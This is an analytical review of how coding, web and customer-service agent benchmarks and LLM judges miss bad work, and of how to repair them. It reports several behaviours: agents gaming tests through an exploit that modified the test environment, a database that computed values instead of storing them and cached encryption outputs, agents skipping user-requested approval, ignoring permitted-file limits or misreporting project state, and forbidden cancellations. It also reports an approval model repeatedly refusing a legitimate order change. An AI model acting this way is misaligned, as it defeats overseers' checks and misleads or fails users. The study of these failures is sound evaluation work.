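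Yu and colleagues separate two reasons why tests miss mistakes in a patch. Sometimes the tests never run the code that the patch changes, and sometimes they run it only on inputs that don't reveal the mistake. In an example of the second, the task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database client. The new method accepts only text. The original fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. The original test doesn't catch this because it tries only the password "secret", which is already text.

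To find more gaps like this, Yu and colleagues had a language model write "mutants", versions of the correct patch with a subtle mistake that the existing tests didn't catch. They then generated new tests to catch the mutants. To try to keep the new tests from being too strict, the researchers loosened any that rejected a harmless variation of the correct patch. Three language models voted on which variations were harmless.

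Some of the 19.78% is still open to dispute. The Django task doesn't mention numeric passwords, and an engineer could reasonably regard entering one as the user's mistake. The 25 patches are then wrong only if Django should handle numeric passwords. The share of patches with a definite error could be well below one in five.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, avoided some of this difficulty by starting from work of known quality. They took the correct sequence of actions for 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench and made near misses by removing one step or slightly changing one value. They also made harmless variants, for example by adding an extra lookup. The benchmark's checks passed every harmless variant, but on 33 tasks they also passed at least one near miss. On those 33 tasks, the checks caught an average of only 53% of the near misses.

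On another 24 tasks, all for the airline, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of them. Comparing final states can catch the forbidden cancellation in Im's experiment, but it can't distinguish an agent that explains why it must refuse from one that never answers.

The audit also covered Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks include data analysis and which has a separate script for each task. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 scripts and confirmed errors in 27 of them by running counterexamples. One script checks a survival analysis by searching the agent's code for five text patterns. A single line that never runs can match all five, so the script passes an analysis that uses random numbers in place of the survival times. A second AI agent tried to refute the suspected faults in these scripts. Of those it could not refute, 91 made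 the script too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

An agent can also interfere with the check. Zhang and colleagues mention an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. It worked because the tests ran in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify. Such a setup violates Rhodes's condition that a check should read only records the agent can't write.

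### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The registration task had a written email requirement that the tests did not check. Sometimes there is no written requirement at all, as with the missing data storage in the next example.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it when queried. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its data by a predictable pattern, so the new program could calculate each value on request. Real customers' data follows no such pattern, and the program would have lost all of it.

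Krentsel and colleagues, who include Ion Stoica of Berkeley, admit that they hadn't thought to write down that a database must store what its users give it. They call this a requirement gap, a difference between what people want and what they have written down. The predictable data is a model gap, a difference between test conditions and real ones. An evaluation gap occurs when a test fails to enforce a written requirement under the stated conditions. A formal proof can close an evaluation gap, but it can't supply a forgotten requirement.

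Human programmers fill many gaps in the requirements without noticing, because they know what databases are for. An agent may know this too, but it can try thousands of versions against the same tests, and the process keeps whichever scores best.

#### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Tests also rarely check code quality. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 patches written by agents. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all projects that supply problems to SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and assumed the maintainers would reject any that had failed.

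The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would any contribution, and nobody told them which ones came from a model. Because such reviews depend partly on taste, the researchers also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

The researchers treated that 68% as the best score an agent could reasonably get and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

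Fussiness over details doesn't seem to be the main explanation. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and counting every patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success hardly changed the results.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or didn't solve the reported problem. Of these, only the style problems were outside what the tests were meant to cover. The other two kinds of rejection are false passes, so they support Yu and colleagues' finding, with human judgement in place of generated tests.

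The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and had only style problems. The benchmark would therefore have shown clear progress between the two models, even though maintainers would still have rejected most of the same work.

The researchers don't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automated tests and style checks that normally accompany a review, and they may have recognized the old human patches. The study covers three projects and one way of running the agents. Its newest model is from 2025, so the gap could be quite different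 for current models.

#### One false fail in 27, or 59.4%?

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. At first, this seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the problems it audited were flawed, mostly because their tests reject correct solutions.

Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose its sample. If a test rejects nearly every correct solution, a model will fail it repeatedly, so the problems that o3 struggled with should include most of those with unfair tests. The flawed problems make up 59.4% of that group but 16.4% of the benchmark, assuming that the other 362 problems are sound.

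The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers asked whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. If a task has an unfair test and the patch is wrong, or works but is too messy to accept, the engineers count a flaw but the maintainers don't count a false fail. The agents in the maintainers' study included fairly weak models, which probably produced many patches that deserved to fail.

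Twenty-seven problems are also very few, and the researchers didn't select them at random, since the patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample of 27, finding one case would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 19% (95% confidence interval).

Neither figure gives the share of correct patches that the tests reject. To estimate it, someone would have to run the tests on a random sample of patches that had been judged correct without them. Until then, OpenAI's result is more useful for comparing leading models, because they have solved most of the fair problems and differ mainly on the rest. The maintainers' rejections matter more to a company deciding whether passing the tests is enough reason to merge an agent's patch.

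#### What trajectories show when every check passes

Tests on the final code also leave out how the agent behaved while working. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026), agents worked through 16 Java programming scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one rather rude. Scripts ran the projects' tests, looked for errors in the code and checked that the agent had changed only the files it was allowed to. An LLM judge then read each trajectory and scored the result, the agent's compliance with instructions, its avoidable mistakes, its tool use and how pleasant it was to work with.

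A run can pass every script even though the agent took a brittle shortcut, skipped a check the user had asked for, or gave a false account of the project's state. These problems are visible in the trajectory. For example, if a user asks the agent to get approval before editing any files and the agent makes a correct edit without asking, a script that only runs the tests will pass it. An engineer could write another script to check that the agent asked for approval, but would have to anticipate the problem first.

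Two versions of the DeepSeek V4 model, Pro and Flash, both passed the formal checks in 87.5% of their runs. In side-by-side comparisons, the judge found that Pro followed instructions better, particularly in pausing when it should and staying within the permitted files. Flash ignored such limits more often and finished more of the work. The pass rates don't show this difference, which would matter to someone choosing between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the highest pass rate, 90.6%, but scored only 62 out of 100 for following instructions.

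The ranking may be unreliable. Each agent has only 32 runs, so one more pass adds about three percentage points to its score. When Podivilov and colleagues repeated one agent's runs five times, half of the 32 cases sometimes passed and sometimes failed. They also haven't formally compared the judge with human reviewers, and their own company, Explyt, makes the top-ranked agent. The reviews are more convincing for finding specific problems, because each one points to a place in the trajectory where a developer can check the complaint.

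### Repairing the checks

The most direct way to avoid brittle tests is to write them from the instruction, without looking at a solution. Bercovich proposes a version of Anthropic's two-expert test in which each expert writes tests from the instruction, and any solution that passes one set should also pass the other. The Pylint task falls far short of this standard because a second expert would have no reason to import `get_annotation`. A better test would run pyreverse on a small class and look for `a : String` in the output.

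When an instruction allows several approaches, either the tests have to accept all of them or the author has to narrow the instruction. Bercovich usually finds narrowing the instruction simpler. *Multi-step SWE* keeps instructions and tests consistent by basing both on material from outside the benchmark, such as a published specification, and makes sure the agent has access to it or a reference to it.

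Tests that accept many approaches can still let bad work through. DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, uses handwritten tests meant to accept any implementation that does what the task asks. Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest official checks they examined. But when they deleted one block of changes at a time from each task's correct patch, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks.

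So test writers also need to try their tests on varied solutions, including correct ones that look unlike their own and wrong ones that nearly work. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects 82,579 patches for 619 tasks to measure whether a set of tests accepts correct patches and rejects wrong ones. But it counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so it inherits any faults in those tests. A new test that rightly rejects a bad patch will look too strict if the official tests accept that patch.

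Bercovich recommends running agents on a new task in batches of five and reading what they did. If several reach the same "wrong" answer, the test may be at fault. Another technique is to give an agent far more help than usual, including the method it should use. If it still fails, the task's author should suspect the test. On the Pylint task, detailed advice about reading type hints would help the agent little, but telling it to name its function `get_annotation` would help a great deal.

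Designers can also ask agents to cheat. During the development of *Multi-step SWE*, one such attack saved an encryption function's outputs and returned them when the same inputs were repeated. This made the function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The designers now change the inputs on every timed call. Unpredictable values would also have exposed Stoica's database agent. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) presents his group's later system for generating databases, which includes an AI auditor that looks for such tricks and adds tests against them.

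Models tend to write tests that are too strict. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes tests and tried it on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Its tests rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent had done nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Anyone using model-written tests should at least confirm that they accept a solution known to be correct.

People still have to review the tests and the trajectories. Bercovich finds that LLM judges catch some problems and invent others. One judge called an instruction incomplete because a test assumed a person was less than three metres tall. The best human reviewer could solve the task and has experience designing tasks, since subject experts don't necessarily foresee all the ways an agent might solve the task or cheat.

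One careful review may not catch every flawed problem. Three engineers had examined each of the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI included it in 2024. The second audit had more reviewers per problem, who could also use 64 attempts by a capable model to see where to look. Benchmark designers could repeat the audit whenever stronger models become available, checking both the problems that models persistently fail and a random sample of those they pass.

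## How accurate are human and LLM judges on agent work?

A judge can notice that code is unreadable or that a refusal makes no sense, even if nobody wrote a check for it. Judges' accuracy varies widely between studies. In Im's experiment with customer-service agents, the main LLM judge passed about 92% of the conversations that people marked as failures. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that an LLM judge matched mechanical checks on 99.87% of attempts at web tasks. Much of this difference probably comes from what the judges could see and how ambiguous the tasks were. People also disagree about agents' work, on some questions so often that their labels are a weak standard for testing a judge.

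### Web agents in 2025

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four models. The agents shopped, posted on forums, looked up facts and used office software. Six researchers who study web agents marked whether each attempt had succeeded. On a subset that two people marked, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

The study then tested 12 LLM judges. It mainly measured precision, the share of the attempts a judge passed that had succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of each judge's passes were false. The benchmarks' own mechanical checks had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the successful attempts. For example, one question asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence fails, because the check accepts only the words "Acadia National Park".

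The judges typically erred by overlooking part of the request. One user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped there, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. An agent's wording can also sway a judge.

We can calculate both kinds of error on WebArena, one of the study's five benchmarks, from the published percentages. People marked 119 of 310 attempts there as successful and 191 as failed.

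| Evaluator | Attempts passed | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 151 | 45 of 191 (24%) | 13 of 119 (11%) |
| WebArena's own check | 81 | 17 of 191 (9%) | 55 of 119 (46%) |

These errors don't shift every agent's score by the same amount, so they can change a ranking. Human labelers marked 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's attempts as successful and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's. But the Qwen2.5-VL agent scored higher than the GPT-4o agent under both the judge and the mechanical check.

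All of these judges ran on models that are now old. They are a useful starting point, but one might have expected newer models to do much better.

### One cancellation and four evaluators

Im's study from November 2026 used 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from tau2-bench. Two agent models attempted each task several times, with and without safeguards, which produced 2,160 conversations. Four evaluators marked all of them.

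One of them contains the forbidden airline cancellation mentioned earlier. The policy allows cancellations only under certain conditions, and nothing in the conversation shows that those conditions were met.

The benchmark's check failed the agent because the gold annotation contains no cancellation. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed the agent. The judge had a transcript of the messages and tool calls, but not the policy or the gold annotation.

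Im also wrote a very simple mechanical check called the boundary evaluator. It compares whether the task requires a change to the database with whether the agent made one. Here the agent made a change when the task required none, so the boundary evaluator labelled the conversation a "premature commitment". Unlike the benchmark's plain fail, this label identifies the kind of mistake.

The fourth evaluator was the same LLM judge with the whole policy document added to its prompt. If the original judge had missed forbidden changes only because it didn't know the rules, this version should have caught them.

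Of 120 conversations that two people labelled, 11 contained a forbidden change like the cancellation. The benchmark's check and the boundary evaluator caught all 11, but the judge passed them all, whether or not it was given the policy.

Im considered whether the judge had missed the evidence because its input cut each tool result after 600 characters and removed the middle of long transcripts. Given complete transcripts, the judge caught one of the 11 forbidden changes when it wasn't shown the policy and none when it was, so the cuts were not the main problem. The judge may have given too much weight to whether the customer was satisfied. Its prompt included the simulated customer's reason for contacting the airline, and a customer who asks for a cancellation and gets one would be satisfied.

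The boundary evaluator needs someone to record in advance whether each task calls for a change, and it never examines what the change was. An agent that cancels the wrong reservation therefore passes if the task called for a cancellation. The annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The boundary evaluator caught 24 of them, the benchmark's check caught 40, and the judge caught 8. In most of the conversations the boundary evaluator missed, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong.

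Without safeguards, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail conversations. Im suggests that the airline tasks contain more requests that an agent must refuse, so the airline figure is a poor guide to how often agents would make forbidden changes with ordinary customers.

### How many failures did the judge pass?

The judge and the benchmark's check agreed on only 56.2% of the 2,160 conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed.

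The judge passed 2,065 conversations in total, or 95.6%. If it gave verdicts at random at that rate, two readings of the same conversation would still match about 92% of the time, so its 98.2% agreement with itself is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks.

To find out whether the judge or the check was right, Im compared both with labels from human annotators, who had not seen any evaluator's verdict or the gold annotations. The 120 conversations were chosen to cover different kinds of disagreement, so Im weighted the results to estimate rates for the full 2,160. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the judge matched the human labels in 58.4% of conversations, and the benchmark's check matched them in 81.8%.

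Im reports a false-pass figure of 0.399 for the judge and a false-fail figure of 0.018. Both must be shares of all conversations, because their sum, 0.417, matches the judge's overall rate of disagreement with people (1 − 0.584 = 0.416) within rounding. The 0.399 is therefore not the share of bad conversations that the judge passed.

That share follows from another of Im's results. An evaluator that passed everything would match the human labels 56.8% of the time, so people failed the remaining 43.2%. The judge passed 0.399 / 0.432, or about 92%, of the conversations that people failed. The same calculation gives the other rates in this table:

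| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Bad conversations passed | Good conversations failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing everything | 56.8% | 100% | 0% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 92% | 3% |
| LLM judge with the policy | 62.2% | 88% | 0% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 50% | 3% |
| Benchmark's own check | 81.8% | 16% | 20% |

The judge did barely better than an evaluator that passes everything. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement with people runs from 47.9% to 68.7%. Even the top of that range is well below the 81.8% agreement of the benchmark's check, although that check failed about a fifth of the good conversations.

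### Would a stronger judge help?

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, so Im also tried GPT-4.1 and a much stronger reasoning model, GPT-5.6 Sol. All three judged complete transcripts of the 120 labelled conversations. The shares in the table are calculated as before.

| Judge | Bad conversations passed | Good conversations failed | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 10 of 11 |
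| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 89% | 0% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 79% | 8% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |

Without the policy, Sol was clearly better than the smaller models. It agreed with people on 73.7% of conversations and erred about equally in both directions. But it still passed more than half of the forbidden changes, and overall it agreed with people no more often than the boundary evaluator, which makes no model calls. The benchmark's check was still significantly more accurate.

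Adding the policy made Sol far too strict. It caught every forbidden change, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. Its agreement with people dropped to 58.0%, about the same as that of the original judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which had missed nearly every failure.

Some of those 40 conversations may contain real breaches. The annotators judged policy compliance only by the final state, so they ignored mistakes that an agent had corrected along the way. A judge given the rules might count those mistakes as breaches. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17% of the database changes in the same airline domain broke the policy even though the final state was right. But breaches at that rate probably couldn't account for most of the 40.

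Im tested models from only one company, with one basic prompt, so a different model or better instructions might avoid both extremes. But the results show that a judge's strictness can change completely with the model and the contents of the prompt. A team that has measured its judge's accuracy should measure it again after changing either.

### How often do people agree?

Human labels are the standard in all these comparisons, so their quality matters. Im and a product manager from the same company both labelled the conversations. They agreed fairly well about whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but much less about whether it had followed the policy.

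| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 |
| Was it right to change the database or leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.477 |
| Did it follow the policy? (after clarifying the criterion) | 74.2% | 0.306 |

Comparing the annotators' labels with the final labels gives a rough idea of how often each person was wrong. On the question about handling the request, the annotators disagreed on 19 of the 120 conversations. In each disagreement, one of them had to differ from the final label, so each was wrong about 8% of the time on average. The same calculation gives about 13% for the policy question. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out mistakes that both annotators made, and because the same two people decided the final labels.

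Even so, one careful person was far more accurate than the GPT-4.1 mini judge on the first question. Im also repeated the comparison using only labels the annotators had independently agreed on. The benchmark's check still beat the judge by 28 percentage points, so the judge's poor result didn't depend on how the annotators settled their disagreements.

On the policy question, however, an evaluator that called every conversation compliant would match the final labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the four evaluators did better. This could mean they are all bad at detecting breaches, but the labels are too uncertain to say which is best, and Im doesn't rank them. It would make sense to find out why two people with the same policy document give different answers before trying to improve a judge on a question like this.

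Experts also disagree about work in their own field. When the open-source maintainers reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%.

### What the judge can see

An LLM judge on desktop tasks was more accurate than Im's original judge but less accurate than scripts. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, with scripts that inspect each application's state afterwards. People marked 120 completed attempts. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 of them, and the LLM judge matched it on 95.

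The judge and the scripts used the same checklist but different evidence. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, looked at screenshots from the steps it considered most relevant, and could ask for more. But serious mistakes can be almost invisible in a screenshot. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result looks nearly right, but a script that reads the cells can easily tell the difference. In programs that rely on a terminal, the evidence may have scrolled off the screen.

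On individual checklist items, the judge agreed with people 92.2% of the time, and the scripts agreed with people 97.3% of the time. The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task has about seven checks on average, and one wrong answer can turn a pass into a fail.

The scripts needed a lot of repair to become this accurate. Wei and colleagues found many of the faults by running an agent on 450 simple tasks and comparing the scripts' verdicts with those of an LLM evaluator. They traced 76 disagreements to faults in the scripts and fixed 68. This raised the scripts' agreement with people on the 120 attempts from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the scripts were only about six points ahead of the judge's 79.2%.

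The comparison also leaves out work better suited to a judge. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because a script couldn't fully check them. In a diagram, for instance, a script may detect an arrow and two boxes but can't reliably detect whether the arrow connects them.

The judge in Ishmam and Marino's TimeWarp had a much easier job. The benchmark recreates encyclopedia, news and shopping sites in designs from different periods of the web. One task asks how many sound bars cost less than $150, and the reference answer is "Two". The judge, GPT-5.1, receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, so it can accept "2" and reject "3" without examining any websites. People agreed with its verdicts on 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen trajectories, which Ishmam and Marino attribute to the tasks' low ambiguity. A small open model, Gemma-4 12B, gave the same verdict as GPT-5.1 on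 99.74% of another set, which also suggests that the comparison was easy.

Even here, some ambiguity remained. In one test case, a user ordered three products and asked for the confirmation codes. The judge rejected an answer that listed the right codes in a different order, while a human reviewer accepted it.

The 99.87% agreement between GPT-5.1 and the mechanical checks is also very weak evidence about how often either evaluator would accept bad work, because the sample included at most 11 failures. The attempts came from a strong agent that worked from plans people had refined, and GPT-5.1 passed 757 of the 768. A script that accepted every attempt would have agreed with GPT-5.1 on 98.6% of them.

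| Study | What the judge had | What it had to decide | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | Transcript, without the policy or correct outcome | Whether the agent handled the request correctly | 58.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | Checklist, action log and selected screenshots | Whether the application's state met each item | 79.2% |
| Ishmam and Marino | Reference answer and the agent's answer | Whether the answers matched | 98.5% |

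The order fits the explanation that judges do better with direct evidence and a clear question. It doesn't prove this, because the studies used different judge models and had different proportions of successful attempts.

More evidence doesn't always help, either. Sol became less accurate when it had the policy. In Lù and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4o mini judge's precision fell slightly, from 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page to 62.1% when it also received a text description of the page's structure.

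Leaving out one fact can still make a verdict wrong. Some of Im's agents needed approval from another LLM before changing the database. In one retail conversation, a customer asked for a legitimate change to a pending order, but the approving model rejected the request five times. From the second rejection on, its stated reason was that the conversation didn't confirm the order was pending. The order's status appeared 950 characters into a tool result, but the system had cut the text off after 800. The agent never made the change, yet the LLM judge passed the conversation.

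### Deliverables without a correct answer

Many deliverables have no reference answer and leave no database entry to inspect. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, slides, design files and other formats, and take an expert seven hours on average.

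For the 220 public tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable habits and the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how closely graders agreed when comparing a model's work with a human's. They gave each pair of graders 1 for the same verdict, 0 for opposite preferences and 0.5 if only one called a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8% between pairs of experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

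Both figures are fairly low, although the automated grader looks nearly as good as an expert. Two people who chose a winner by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time on average. The experts were about 21 points above that and the automated grader about 16. Experts considered style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy, and two competent professionals can weigh these differently. One may prefer a thorough report and the other a short one without either necessarily being wrong.

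Agreement was highest on the work of weaker models, which experts could more easily tell apart from a professional's, so grading gets harder as models improve. The automated grader was also less reliable on work from OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because they required internet access or programming languages it couldn't run. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts and don't regard the automated grader as a full substitute for them.

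A model's average score can be informative even if individual verdicts are noisy. The study collected nine expert comparisons per model for each task, so random differences between graders largely cancel out over 220 tasks. A bias that most experts share, such as favoring attractive formatting, doesn't cancel out. An expert's preference for the model's work also doesn't show that the work is acceptable. The model's financial forecast might be better than the professional's and still contain an error that makes it unusable.

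When the paper appeared, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A few months later, Arora (2025) discussed a win rate of 70.9% in *GDPVAL*, a post that covered GPT-5.2. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now runs a leaderboard based on GDPval, with Elo ratings as used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These ratings aren't comparable with the earlier win rates against professionals. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of ten points means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the top three are practically tied.

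## Can a model tell which criteria need a judge?

Benchmark designers usually decide in advance which criteria get a script and which get a judge. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses a script whenever the deliverable can be reduced to something a program can measure, such as bytes, fields, shapes or the behaviour of running code. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) recommends a similar division for models that draw diagrams from written descriptions. A parser checks the diagram's syntax, and an LLM judge assesses its logic.

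Companies can sort a written policy in the same way. Im proposes converting each clause of a policy into a check where possible and setting aside the clauses that are open to interpretation, but leaves this for future work. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) sorted three sets of agent rules by hand and concluded that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), including 42 of the 51 in tau2-bench. Most of the 93 need only a simple test before a tool call, such as checking that the customer who wants to cancel a ticket owns it. Code can't enforce the rule that an agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, because somebody has to decide what counts as asking explicitly.

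A few people can sort 126 requirements by whether a script can check them. An agent that gives financial advice has to follow far more rules, and the firm that runs it didn't write them. Rhodes cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations, thousands of which can apply to a single firm. Nobody has marked the ones a script can check, so a firm might ask a language model to do it. Rhodes tested whether models can identify them correctly.

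Whether a criterion needs interpretation doesn't change from case to case, so a firm could decide this once for each criterion and reuse the answer. Rhodes therefore exaggerates the work by describing the decision as recurring on every action the agent takes. But people would still need a long time to read thousands of rules with several criteria each.

### Over-claims and under-claims

Rhodes uses "over-claim" to mean giving a script a criterion that needs a judge, such as materiality in the disclosure example. An "under-claim" is giving a judge a criterion that a script could settle, such as the three-day deadline.

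Many companies already send difficult cases to a stronger model or a person, but this doesn't protect them from over-claims. A script returns a pass or fail with no indication of uncertainty, so nothing prompts anyone to review the result.

Suppose a firm's agents trigger N evaluations a month, scripts handle a fraction q of them, and a fraction f of the scripted evaluations needed a judge. If a judge call costs c, the firm saves Nqc a month, but Nqf of its verdicts come from scripts that can't settle the question. Rhodes measured an f of about 0.11 for Claude Sonnet on regulatory text. At that rate, a firm with a million evaluations a month, half of them scripted, would get about 55,000 such verdicts a month.

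The errors also accumulate within a rule. If a model has a 90% chance of sorting each criterion correctly, and its errors are independent, it has only a 53% chance of sorting all the criteria in a six-part rule correctly.

### How the models sorted 832 criteria

Rhodes used four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each had to label every criterion as checkable or as needing judgement, and the instructions didn't allow "unsure".

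The 832 criteria came from six sources. The clear cases were 120 formatting instructions from the benchmark IFEval, which scripts can check, and 80 open-ended tasks from MT-Bench, which need a judge. Another 175 criteria came from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers, and 73 from the rules of a working credit agent. Rhodes added 328 synthetic ones. Repeating the test with reworded instructions and criteria brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

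On the clear cases, agreement between pairs of models (kappa) ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. It was 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory text and 0.38 to 0.64 on the agent's rules. The four models did not all agree on 65% of the AI Act criteria and 52% of the FINRA ones.

The models differed greatly in how many criteria they called checkable. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 regulatory criteria checkable, while Llama called 145 checkable, including all but two of GPT-4o's. On the agent's rules, GPT-4o called more checkable than Llama did, 62 to 48. The counts below are calculated from Rhodes's percentages. The last row shows a small reasoning model that Rhodes added later to see whether thinking before answering would help.

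| Model | Over-claims, regulatory text (of 78) | Under-claims, regulatory text (of 153) | Over-claims, agent rules (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 (1%) | 113 (74%) | 17 (71%) |
| Claude Opus | 5 (6%) | 83 (54%) | 7 (29%) |
| Claude Sonnet | 17 (22%) | 18 (12%) | 15 (62%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 (37%) | 37 (24%) | 11 (46%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 32 (41%) | 16 (10%) | 22 (92%) |

A firm can't assume that the most cautious model on one set of rules will be cautious on another. GPT-4o almost never over-claimed on regulatory text, but it over-claimed more than the other three original models on the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that agent rules look mechanical because they mention database fields.

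Despite the low kappas, at least one model did better than guessing. Sonnet sorted 196 of the 231 regulatory criteria correctly (85%), whereas answering "checkable" every time would have scored 66%. Results were much worse on the agent's 73 rules. GPT-4o sorted 52 correctly, and Llama and the DeepSeek model 50 each, but answering "checkable" every time would have got 49.

These scores depend on imperfect reference labels. A language model labelled the regulatory text, so Sonnet's 85% could partly reflect tendencies that the two models share. The labels for the agent's rules came from the rule set's own grading methods. Rhodes counted 24 of these criteria as needing a judge, but 20 of them were labelled "both". Counting them this way is defensible, since a script would settle only part of the question, but a model that called one of them checkable was partly right. The other four needed only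 a judge, and GPT-4o called three of them checkable.

Rhodes also had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but all four now erred towards caution. They over-claimed on 3 to 18% of the rules that needed a judge and under-claimed on 45 to 85% of the checkable ones. Rhodes attributes the change to using whole rules, which a script can rarely check completely. The evidence that models disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence that some of them over-claim heavily on regulation.

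The title of Rhodes's paper, which says that language models cannot draw this boundary, is too strong. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the model added later has only 14 billion parameters. The results are a good reason to test a current model before trusting it with this job, but they don't show how well it would do.

### Does a more detailed rubric help?

To test whether the models needed clearer instructions, Rhodes wrote a much longer version with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of criteria without a unanimous label fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. Rhodes had decided beforehand that a drop of more than five percentage points would support the objection that the original instructions were at fault, and acknowledges that these drops do.

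However, the models were right on only 41 (58%) of the 71 regulatory criteria on which they became unanimous. Answering "checkable" for all 71 would have been right on 53. Rhodes then swapped the eight examples for eight others that were just as correct. With these, the models were right on 76% of the criteria on which they became unanimous. Much of the benefit therefore depends on which examples the author chooses.

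With the first set of examples, 29 of the 30 mistakes were under-claims. A firm that worries more about missed violations than about the cost of judge calls might accept those mistakes. But the longer rubric didn't reduce disagreement on the agent's own rules, where over-claims are the bigger problem. Twelve criteria became unanimous and twelve others stopped being unanimous, so the share without agreement stayed at 33%.

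### Testing the script instead of trusting the label

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, which uses the models' labels only to choose candidates. It then has a model write the script and tests whether the script deserves to replace a judge:

1. Several models label the criterion. If all of them call it checkable, it becomes a candidate. The procedure can try other criteria afterwards if the budget allows.
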